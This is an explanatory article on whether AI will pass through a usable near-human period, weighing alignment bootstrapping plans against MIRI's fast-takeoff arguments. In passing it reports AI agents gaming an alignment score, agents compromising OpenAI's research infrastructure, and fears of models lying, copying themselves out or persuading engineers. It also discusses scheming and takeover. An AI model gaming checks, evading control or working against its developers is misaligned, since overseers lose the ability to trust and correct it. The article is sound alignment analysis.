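# The argument that AI will never sit at human level across the board

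## What "human level" means and why a period at that level matters

Some plans for keeping very advanced AI under control depend on a period when AI can do safety research about as well as people can but is not yet far beyond them. AI researchers disagree on whether such a period will ever occur.

The research is on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Developers do much of this today by having people rate a system's answers and then training the system to give answers more like the ones they prefer. The method works only as far as people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

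Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses the best humans in all important cognitive work. Nobody has built such a system, and nobody knows how to align one, since people could not reliably check what it did.

AI that was still roughly as capable as its makers might help close that gap. This would require a near-human period, when AI can do the work of human researchers but is not yet vastly beyond them. Pessimists, chiefly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expect no usable period because they think AI will pass human level quickly in each kind of work, and at different times in different kinds. Others think a usable period is coming or has already begun. They point to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting text and have improved at a wide range of tasks over several years.

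### Using AI to align AI

Alignment bootstrapping means using roughly human-level AI to work out how to align the stronger AI that follows. People first align a system about as capable as themselves, which ought to be easier than aligning a superintelligence because they can still follow most of what it does. They then run many copies of it to research how to align a somewhat stronger system. Once that system exists and people have reason to trust it, it takes over the research, and the cycle repeats.

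OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. To check the first automated researcher, the team planned to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

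In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike pictured people handing over one type of task after another to AI, rather than one employee's whole job at a time. He wanted 99% or 99.9% of the tasks automated in the end. The figures are this high because the work left to people limits the speed-up. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, which is 10 times at 90%, 100 times at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%. A single skill in which AI stays below human level can therefore hold back the whole plan. If that skill takes up a tenth of the researchers' time, research can go at most 10 times as fast, however good AI is at everything else.

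Filan asked what would be left for an automated alignment researcher to do, since anyone able to align a system that clever might seem to have solved the problem already. Leike answered that extensions of today's methods might be enough for a roughly human-level system doing one kind of work, but would not be enough for something vastly smarter that works on everything at once. For that, he thought people might need quite different methods, perhaps with mathematical guarantees. He did not expect the first automated researcher to find those methods. Its job would be to align its next version, which could then make a better attempt at finding them.

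The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to the promised share. By then the team had published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but nothing like an automated researcher. So the plan ended for lack of support before anyone could find out whether it worked.

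OpenAI continued to pursue the idea after the team ended. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it now had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects such a system to work on alignment as well.

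Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tried small versions of the bootstrapping step. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weak model as its teacher. On the scale used, 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as it could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days. The nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at about $22 per agent-hour. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the best method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. It also caught some of the agents gaming the score.

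Anthropic described a more realistic test in August 2026. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 repair alignment failures in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on the chosen benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full procedure. The weaker model therefore aligned the stronger one nearly as well as the company's own process did, though only on failures that somebody already knew how to measure. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

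In both experiments the agents had a numerical score to improve. Much alignment research has no such score, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, bases its objection on this. When there are no clear criteria and people make systematic errors of judgement, training tends to leave an agent with the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. The result could be a convincing safety case for a dangerous system, even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. Bootstrapping could therefore fail even if it gets the near-human period it needs.

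The case for trying anyway is partly about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith worries that AI could do most of the work of making AI more capable while slow and scarce humans do the work of making it safe. Unless the safety work turned out to be small, the humans would run out of time. How bad this would be depends on how fast or slow takeoff is, meaning how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. How much time the alignment work would need is a separate and difficult question.

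### The human range and the time AI takes to cross it

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* calls the phrase "human level" ill-defined, partly because people differ enormously in how well they do any given mental task. It is more exact to speak of a human range than a single level. The human range in a domain is the span of performance from a human beginner to the best human, and the crossing time is how long AI takes to go from the bottom of that range to the top.

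Chess is a good illustration because skill is measured on a numerical scale. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) of the points in their games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200, and uses the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014 as the top of the range. Under this formula, a beginner would win about one point from Carlsen in 160,000 games. A program had reached about 800 by 1957, and the program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, so programs took about 49 years to cross the human range.

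The same history gives much shorter periods if the range starts at a higher level. Mac Hack VI, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played at very roughly 1500 in the late 1960s, so machines took a little under 40 years to get from the level of a trained amateur to the top. Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, reached 2250 in 1983, so getting from professional level to the top took 23 years. The length also depends on the end point. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, which was 14 years after machines reached professional level. AI Impacts uses a later end point, reasoning that winning one match does not establish a higher rating.

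These numbers are rough, because the 1957 rating comes from a graph for which AI Impacts could find no source, and ratings from different organisations are not exactly comparable. Still, no plausible correction would make 49 years and 14 years the same, so calling progress through the human range "slow" or "fast" means little without specifying the two ends of that range.

The lower part of the human range matters little for alignment research. An AI with the research ability of a first-year student is an assistant at best, and Carlsmith sets his milestone at research on the level of top human experts or above. A near-human period in research would therefore begin close to the top of the human range and extend some way past it, and its length could be quite different from the crossing time. Chess programs, for example, kept improving after 2006. By July 2020 the best of them had a rating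 of 3558, against which the best human in history could expect about two points in a hundred games. At some point in those 14 years the programs went from slightly better than people to vastly better, but the rating scale doesn't show where. Missing that point does no harm in chess, but in alignment research it would be roughly when people stop being able to judge the work, so it would be useful to know when it was coming.

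### Three meanings of "human level across the board"

A claim about AI in general has to cover many ranges at once, and here people use the same words for different things.

Taken literally, "human level across the board" would mean that AI is about as good as a human at every skill and no better at any. Computer arithmetic rules this out, because any AI runs on a machine that can do billions of sums a second, and nobody would remove that ability just to match humans. Language models were oddly weak at arithmetic for a while. Filan remarked in 2023 that GPT-4 could recall more facts than any person but did worse at arithmetic than a person with pen and paper. Giving such a model a calculator takes its arithmetic from below human level to far above it in one step. The pessimists are right that AI will never be at human level in this sense, but hardly anyone expects it to be.

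"Human level" can also mean that AI is at least as good as a human at every skill. Surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022 used a definition of this kind, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts (2014) pointed out that the first machine to meet this standard would be much better than a human at many skills, and might look "very super-human". AI reaches human level in this sense only when it matches humans at the last skill, and its other skills keep improving until then. If the last skill comes late enough, AI could already be close to superintelligence by that point, without having gone through a near-human period. A long near-human period is possible if the skills reach human level at around the same time.

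AI Impacts also separates AI that can match a human at any price from AI that can do so at the price of hiring a human. Bootstrapping needs the second kind because it relies on running many copies. Anthropic's figure of $22 an hour suggests that price is not the main obstacle, at least for tasks agents can already do.

Bootstrapping requires something narrower than either of these. AI has to be at least as good as people at the skills alignment research needs, while not yet being far beyond them in dangerous skills such as hacking and manipulation. Its other abilities can vary widely. Leike had this meaning in mind when he told Filan that he worried about whether a model could lie coherently, copy itself out of the company's computers, or persuade an engineer to do so for it, and not about whether it knew a great many facts. He proposed measuring those dangerous abilities and comparing them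 with how much the model helped with research.

Filan doubted that a system could have the skills useful for alignment research without also having the dangerous ones. Good alignment research takes creativity, planning and a close understanding of how an AI might go wrong, and a system with all of that already sounds dangerous. Leike replied that a system could be very useful on small, self-contained tasks without pursuing any long-run goal. Filan did not think this fitted well with automating 99.9% of the work, because that work includes deciding what to do next, which requires an understanding of the whole project. Leike would describe the whole project in the instructions and train the system on whether a person judged each next step to be good, without waiting years to see how the project turned out. He conceded that nobody knows in what order AI will acquire the skills.

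AI may not gain all the research skills at once either. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and the engineering work of making a particular system more aligned. He expects automated experiments to succeed early, because they require nearly the same abilities as ordinary AI research. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it gives no verifiable sign of progress. AI could then enter a near-human period in one part of the research while people still had to do another part themselves.

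Carlsmith expects any AI able to escape human control to be able to do expert-level alignment research too, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. If he is right, the order will be favourable, because the research ability will arrive no later than the ability to escape. But it might arrive only a week earlier, and the argument concerns loss of control as a whole, so it doesn't show that the research ability will come before any particular dangerous skill.

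OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is less encouraging. In July the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and in August it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have hacking abilities at the level it classes as critical. People still set the company's research priorities at the time, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Hacking had therefore become a serious concern before the agents could do a researcher's whole job. OpenAI paused some of its training for about two weeks and then carried on under tighter security.

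## The case that AI will pass human level without stopping there

The pessimists' argument has five steps:

1. Nothing about intelligence makes human ability a natural stopping point.
2. Computers have a great deal of room above it, in speed, memory and copying.
3. AI crosses the human range quickly in each domain.
4. AI enters the human range at different times in different domains.
5. So at no time is AI within the human range in all of them.

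People at MIRI and a few writers close to them developed this argument over nearly twenty years, and each text contains only part of it. All the texts assert the first two steps, but they differ on how fast AI will cross each range. Only MIRI's recent work emphasizes the uneven mix of skills. None of the texts explains when the last step follows from the others.

### Room above human ability

The best-known picture of the argument comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He drew intelligence as a line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, with a long stretch continuing to the right. People usually imagine a shorter line, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky put the two humans close together because they have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex,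 a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences are minor. If his line is right, AI will spend little time between the village idiot and Einstein because there is little distance to cover.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to his own early reading of science fiction, with its planet-sized minds, and admitted that fiction isn't evidence. But Hofstadter had a point, because similar brains can differ greatly in what they achieve, as Yudkowsky's later comparison of chimpanzees with humans illustrates, and the time AI needs to get from one level to the other depends on the difference in achievement. A beginner at chess and a world champion also have much the same brain parts, but they are about 2,000 rating points apart, and programs took 49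 years to cover that distance.

The essay argues more convincingly that minds could surpass Einstein's because evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and arguing over food, not for science. People still need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. It would be a strange coincidence if such a brain were the best possible one for physics. Yudkowsky also calculated that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month. The calculation is loose because it leaves out the weeks of work that usually come before an insight.

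The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, asked whether computers would ever be as smart as humans, thought the best answer was probably "Yes, but only briefly." Some of the limits on the human brain have nothing to do with thinking. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, mentions the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. MIRI's 2025 introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, *The Problem*, also uses the second example. A wider birth canal makes it harder to walk on two legs, and this held back the growth of the brain. By contrast, people can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

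The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a longer list of the machine's advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, written for an online reading group, summarizes the list. Computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. A computer can have far more components than a skull can hold. People can copy software as often as they like and edit it without damaging the original, and some kinds of AI could share memories directly. Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), notes that Bostrom called the advantages "enormous". Bostrom also adopted Yudkowsky's comparison, saying that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. That is close to true by definition, and we can't infer from it how soon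 a superintelligence will follow human-level AI.

In 2015, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubted that more computing power and knowledge would lead to enormously higher intelligence. His informed guess, quoted by Brundage, was that problems may become exponentially harder, so that AI hits a wall that human intelligence may also face. Computers might then end up about as smart as people, only with faster access to much more knowledge. The hypothesis does not explain why the wall should stand at human level in particular, and chess and Go programs passed that level without hitting one. Bengio has since signed a public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

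Most of the hardware advantages concern quantity rather than quality of thought, a distinction Bostrom also makes. A speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, and a collective one consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. An AI could therefore roughly match a good researcher's quality of thought while running a thousand times faster and in a million copies. MIRI treats this as a reason AI won't stay at human level, because an AI that reaches human quality of thought will still have its advantage in speed. But speed and copies are also what make such an AI attractive for alignment bootstrapping, as long as people can still check the work. Extra copies help less with some tasks than with others, since ten people looking for the same fact online will find it only a little sooner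 than one.

### How fast AI crosses each range

Even if AI can go far beyond human ability, it won't necessarily cross the human range quickly. Chess programs took decades to surpass the best human, although much stronger play was possible. The time depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI improves within it, and neither can be inferred from how far ability extends beyond it. The pessimists therefore need separate evidence that AI will cross the range quickly.

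In 2022 Yudkowsky used Go to argue that AI would not stop at human level. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. By his account, it passed everything humans had learned about Go in about a day, without studying any human games. It did not learn from people, so it did not slow down for lack of teachers when it reached their level.

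Yudkowsky also argued that something much smarter than a human could learn from less evidence. A yes-or-no observation can rule out half of the possibilities when both answers are equally likely, so in principle 20 well-chosen observations can pick out one possibility in about a million. Human learners are far from that limit. On timing, he concluded only that, by default, nothing guarantees events will move slowly enough for people to react, which is a weaker claim than that AI will cross every range quickly.

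MIRI makes the broader argument that once people have found a way to automate a mental task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than humans, and on a far greater scale. It says AI spent "little or no time" at the level of top professionals in board games and protein structure prediction. By its account, AI in Go went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Even if this history is accurate, the examples understate how long AI took to cross the whole human range, because professionals occupy only the upper part of it. That upper part matters most for research, though.

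MIRI concludes from this that AI is much less likely to "get stuck for a long period of time" at the level of the best scientists and engineers. Bootstrapping requires AI to improve slowly enough for people to use each generation of systems to work on the next, but it doesn't require AI to get stuck. OpenAI's original plan allowed four years for the whole job, and AI could keep improving throughout that time without ruining the plan.

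Bostrom's argument about speed starts where MIRI's examples end. He asks how long takeoff will last once a machine has human-level general intelligence, and calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, sets out the equation he uses:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

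Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects the effort to increase when AI reaches human level, at first because success attracts investment, and later because the system passes the crossover, his term for the point beyond which its own work drives most of its improvement. He expects recalcitrance to fall or hold steady. He therefore thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one. A moderate takeoff can last years, so his conclusion allows for a near-human period as long as the one OpenAI planned for.

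How fast the system improves after the crossover depends partly on recalcitrance. Suppose the effort put into improving the system is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, because every gain increases the effort by the same proportion. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the added effort and intelligence grows linearly. According to Grace, Bostrom's argument assumes, among other things, that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence, but this does not follow from the equation.

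Grace does not think the argument holds, mainly because she doubts that a system at human level would be anywhere near the crossover. For example, if Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches and the company makes search 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. She also looked for evidence that a surge of investment speeds up a technology. Funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but she found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and several measures of progress. This is one case, and it is evidence only about the effect of the extra investment Bostrom expects. It can't show what happens after the crossover, because renewable energy technology doesn't do research to improve itself.

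In one of his examples, Bostrom suggested that an AI might reach human level and then improve rapidly by reading the whole internet. A commenter on Grace's summary asked why it would not have read most of the internet on the way there. Language models were later trained on a large part of the internet well before they could do a researcher's work, so that source of sudden progress was largely used up before it could shorten a takeoff.

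AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, found none of the arguments for a large jump in AI progress convincing, though it considers the question open. It defines a jump as progress well beyond what past trends would predict, and such jumps are very rare in any technology. But if the human range is as narrow as it is on Yudkowsky's line, AI progressing at the usual rate will cross it quickly even without a jump.

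Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also argue that smooth trends don't rule out a sudden takeoff. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI to nuclear fission. In fission, each neutron sets off a reaction that releases more neutrons, and a small change in the average number decides whether the reaction dies out or runs away. At 0.99 new neutrons for each old one, only about one in 23,000 is left after a thousand rounds, while at 1.01 each has become about 21,000. AI that builds better AI might pass a similar threshold while every measure of its ability was still rising smoothly. They think it probably will, but say that nobody knows where the threshold is. The example makes a sudden takeoff easier to believe in, but it can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

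### When the human ranges overlap

The rest of the argument concerns many skills at once. MIRI expects weak AIs to have a "strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and strong ones to be well outside the human range, and prefers not to think in terms of human-level AI at all. Bostrom also knew that machines overtake people unevenly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes him remarking that calculators already beat us at arithmetic and chess programs at chess. But he considered a machine with enough general intelligence to replace people across the board separately, and his takeoff argument treats that machine's intelligence as a single quantity. He did not argue that its separate skills would never all be at human level at the same time.

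Whether they line up is a question about dates. Suppose AI enters the human range in skill *i* at time *a*ᵢ and leaves it, by passing the best human, at time *b*ᵢ. AI is within every range at a time *t* only if *t* comes after all the entries and before all the exits. Such a time exists only if

largest *a*ᵢ < smallest *b*ᵢ

This is the overlap condition: AI must enter the last range before it leaves the first. If AI takes the same time *w* to cross every range, then each *b*ᵢ is *a*ᵢ + *w*, and the first exit comes *w* after the first entry. The condition becomes

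largest *a*ᵢ − smallest *a*ᵢ < *w*

The left-hand side is the spread, the time between AI entering the first range and entering the last. An overlap requires the spread to be less than the crossing time *w*, and it lasts for *w* minus the spread.

Take three skills whose ranges AI enters in 2025, 2026 and 2028, a spread of three years.

| Skill | AI enters the range | AI leaves it if *w* is two years | AI leaves it if *w* is five years |
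|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Second | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Third | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |

If AI takes two years to cross the human range at each skill, it passes the best human at the first skill in 2027, a year before it reaches a beginner's level at the third, so it is never within the human range at all three at once. If it takes five years, it is within all three ranges from 2028 to 2030.

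Whether the ranges overlap therefore depends on when AI enters each one as well as how long it takes to cross them. Even if AI crossed each range in six months, it would be inside all of them at once for four months if it entered them all within two months. Even if each range took ten years to cross, there would be no overlap if AI entered them 15 years apart. Crossing times can also differ between skills, and one quick crossing can remove the overlap. In the five-year case, if AI crossed the first range in two years instead, it would leave that range in 2027 and the overlap would disappear.

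Adding a skill to the set can delay the last entry into the human range or bring forward the first exit from it, but never the reverse. The pessimists' claim is therefore easiest to defend when it covers every skill, since computers passed people at arithmetic decades ago. A claim about the much shorter list of skills that alignment research needs is harder to establish, because it requires estimates of both the spread and the crossing times, and MIRI gives neither. The last step of MIRI's argument may be true, but the earlier steps do not prove it.

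A threshold would make a small spread more likely. In *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use "human level" for whatever quality allows humans to build a technological civilization, and they do not require AI to equal humans in every skill. If AI lacks one ingredient of that quality and then acquires it, many skills might reach human level at nearly the same time. They would all be at human level together for no longer than the fastest of them takes to cross the human range, which could be very short. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, holds nearly the opposite view. He regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, with no single place to improve it, so a wide spread is more plausible than it would be if one change could suddenly raise every skill.

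Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?* that AI is getting better at an ever wider range of skills and will eventually surpass humans at some of immense practical importance. Their argument doesn't require AI to gain these skills in any particular pattern. They warn against waiting until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task, because there might not be much time left by then.

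The overlap condition is also stricter than bootstrapping requires, since only the research skills and the dangerous ones matter to the plan. Suppose AI becomes better than any human at writing code in 2026 and can do all the research by 2028. If its ability to hack or manipulate goes far beyond human level in 2030, people have two years to use it for the research, but if that happens in 2027, they have none. Uneven skills are compatible with either order, so the pessimists need a further argument that the dangerous skills come first.

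### Why a near-human period might not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares say in the supplement that their case for expecting extinction requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. They argue that even in a slow takeoff, people could not safely rely on AI to solve alignment first, because an AI able to solve it would already be too dangerous to trust with the problem.

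*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that the book separates two versions of the plan to have AI help with alignment. In the weak version, AI only helps people understand whether an AI is aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a relatively unintelligent AI could help with this, but they compare it to learning what goes on inside atoms, which is not a plan for building a reactor that won't melt down. The reviewer finds the comparison misleading because it relies on beliefs about safety requirements that the reviewer thinks are probably wrong.

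In the strong version of the plan to use AI for alignment research, AI does all of the work. Yudkowsky and Soares think a merely human-level AI would fail at this, and that the work requires an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses. Nobody should build or trust such a system before alignment is solved, so the plan can't start until the problem it is meant to solve has been solved.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the plan to have AI solve alignment would fail even if AI stayed near human level for a long time. Let *A* be the level of ability at which AI could solve alignment, and *D* the level at which a misaligned AI could overpower people. An AI that nobody has reason to trust is safe to use only below *D*, so the plan requires *A* to be lower than *D*. They believe it is higher. AI could then stay near human level for fifty years without ever being both able to solve alignment and safe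 to use. People would still gain fifty years for their own research, with some help from the weaker systems.

One weak point is the assumption that a single system must solve the whole problem. In the plan Leike described to Filan, the first automated researcher only has to align its next version, which may take much less than genius. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he was not claiming the problem was beyond human science if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Many fast copies of a human-level researcher might do a century's worth of thinking in much less time, but they could not provide the retries, because he expects the first serious failure with a dangerous system to kill everyone. Leike's bootstrapping plan therefore depends on whether experiments on weaker systems reveal the problems that will matter in stronger ones.

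The argument also assumes that nobody can trust a system able to overpower people. But such a system could be trustworthy, since people might manage to align an AI just capable enough to take over the research even if they could not align a superintelligence directly. MIRI doubts this because developers have no reliable way to give even today's models particular goals. Carlsmith expects AI to be able to do the research no later than it can escape. But if it gains both abilities together, people will still have to trust the first system that can do the work.

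## The case for years of AI near human level

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, made the best-known argument for gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and that the slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much. Weaker systems would then already be transforming the world when superintelligence arrived, and alignment bootstrapping needs those weaker systems.

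### Why useful abilities should improve gradually

The essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated point by point, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at a more familiar 3% it takes more than 23 years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore bring faster growth than the world economy has ever known.

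Christiano expects gradual progress mainly because people invest in whatever is useful. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argued that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have profited by spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, since they would have had six months of enormous profits. A sudden leap from useless to all-powerful would mean that every investor had missed this opportunity. The argument assumes that a system built for half the money would be useful enough to pay for itself, an assumption Yudkowsky disputes.

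Human evolution looks like a counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet only humans build spaceships, so a fairly small change seems to have had an enormous effect. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting for the ability to build things. A trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly as a side effect, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every step. This weakens the evolutionary evidence for a jump, but it doesn't show that usefulness will rise smoothly when people aim for it.

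Christiano makes a similar argument about thresholds. If a general ability to learn makes AI much more valuable, developers will give up some speed or pay more to get it early, so the ability will first appear in systems that are otherwise weak. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself will also come before one that is great at it. But as in nuclear fission, only a tiny improvement may separate the two, and the mediocre AI helps only if it arrives long enough before the great one.

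Christiano accepts that jumps happen, and expects them mainly where little effort has gone before. In the 2021 debate he said it is easier to improve things people haven't spent much money on. In a small field, one rich newcomer can multiply the total effort and make years of progress at once. He thought this might explain the sudden progress in Go, where a large team at DeepMind took on a problem that individual programmers had worked on. He expected anyone close to very powerful AI to be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars, so no newcomer could multiply the total effort in the same way.

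*Foom and Doom 1*, a 2025 essay defending fast takeoff, concedes that when a technology could be extremely profitable, people rarely overlook a breakthrough for years and then make it suddenly. It lists as exceptions wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

A harder problem for Christiano is deciding what counts as a field. Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, but many had worked on balloons and airships. If a small group reached superintelligence by an unfamiliar method, AI would have been a crowded field but the method would not, and his rule could be made to fit afterwards. The rule is most useful as a forecast if superintelligence comes from methods that companies already spend heavily on.

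### Gradual progress can still be quick

In 2021 Christiano predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He expected that when AI output matched human output, AI systems would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful. But he also said that once AI had doubled the pace of all AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings together would take less than a year.

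A comment apparently by Christiano, quoted from the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, describes a simple case in which AI does the same work as people and total output is the sum of the two. Human output stays at 1 while AI output triples every year. In the four years before AI catches up with people, its output rises from about 0.01 to 1, and the total nearly doubles, from 1.01 to 2. A year later AI produces 3 and the total has doubled again, to 4. With a little human growth added, this just meets the definition of a slow takeoff, even though AI goes from a third of human output to three times human output in two years.

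If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have risen by about 12% over the previous four years, so this would be a fast takeoff. AI output grows smoothly in both cases, and only its growth rate differs.

Christiano was also not certain that takeoff would be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post summarizing the debate, reported in 2022 that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The comment with the simple case raised an earlier estimate from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

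According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson used a more detailed model in 2023 to predict about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. If alignment research is among the last jobs AI learns, most of those three years will have passed before AI can do it without people.

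### The 2025 dispute over *The Problem*

The disagreement came up again in August 2025, when MIRI posted *The Problem* on a discussion forum. That version claimed that AI far outperforms any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. MIRI described this pattern as almost too common to mention.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, replied that this had so far been false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing and coding. He conceded that the claim was mostly true for Go if playing "at all" meant beating one of the thousand best professionals, but he considered that standard cherry-picked.

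A MIRI researcher conceded that the passage exaggerated. By the researcher's rough dates, machines took about eight years to go from playing Go at all to far surpassing people, and about forty years in chess. In essay writing and coding, AI was still comparable to humans several years after it first became able to do them. The researcher suggested saying instead that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually can no longer compete "within just a handful of years".

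The researcher also defended a version of the original claim for narrow tasks. Suppose a job requires spotting dogs in photographs with an error rate below 10%, and skilled people manage about 5%. An AI that errs more often than 10% of the time can't do the job at all. Once a better system gets below that limit, it immediately works faster and more cheaply than any person and never gets tired, but it may still make as many mistakes as skilled people do.

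Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that replacing "as soon as" with "a handful of years" would change the whole argument. If AI spent several years about as good as people at broad skills such as software engineering and AI research, everyone would see that something enormous was happening. People could use the systems for alignment research, study them to learn when serious misalignment appears, and give them work they would not trust a superintelligence to do. These systems might be misaligned too, but Shlegeris thought people could probably control them.

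Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funding organization Open Philanthropy, had made a similar case in 2023. He wrote about "human-level-ish" AI, a deliberately loose term for systems with roughly human ability. He thought making such systems safe might be fairly easy, though it might also be extremely hard. If people succeeded, they could put large numbers of copies to work on aligning later systems.

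The MIRI researcher asked whether three years with near-human systems would change the conclusion. Shlegeris answered that it made the question much more complicated, and that he thought AI takeover was about three times less likely as a result. He put the chance of a takeover at about 35%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. The factor of three is a judgement, not a calculation, but applied to a 90% risk it would leave 30%. That is still appalling, but at that level a plan to use the three years well could plausibly compete with a plan to prevent them from starting.

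Another comment on the critics' side broke the hope into two parts. The commenter gave about a 60% chance that AI would not scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers, until some time after it surpassed top experts at nearly everything, and about a 35% chance that this would happen and people would also successfully hand alignment work over to AI. Together, these estimates imply that the handover has a little under a 60% chance of succeeding if AI doesn't scheme early. Nobody in the exchange offered a way to test either estimate.

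On MIRI's side, Yudkowsky answered that people would still have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, however gradually AI became dangerous. Another contributor to *The Problem* thought that people planning to use the period near human level were too confident about what it would look like. The contributor found each of their hopeful scenarios far-fetched and expected the scenarios to fail together, so having many added little safety. The contributor also said that a short introduction for newcomers had no room for a distinction that probably didn't affect the outcome.

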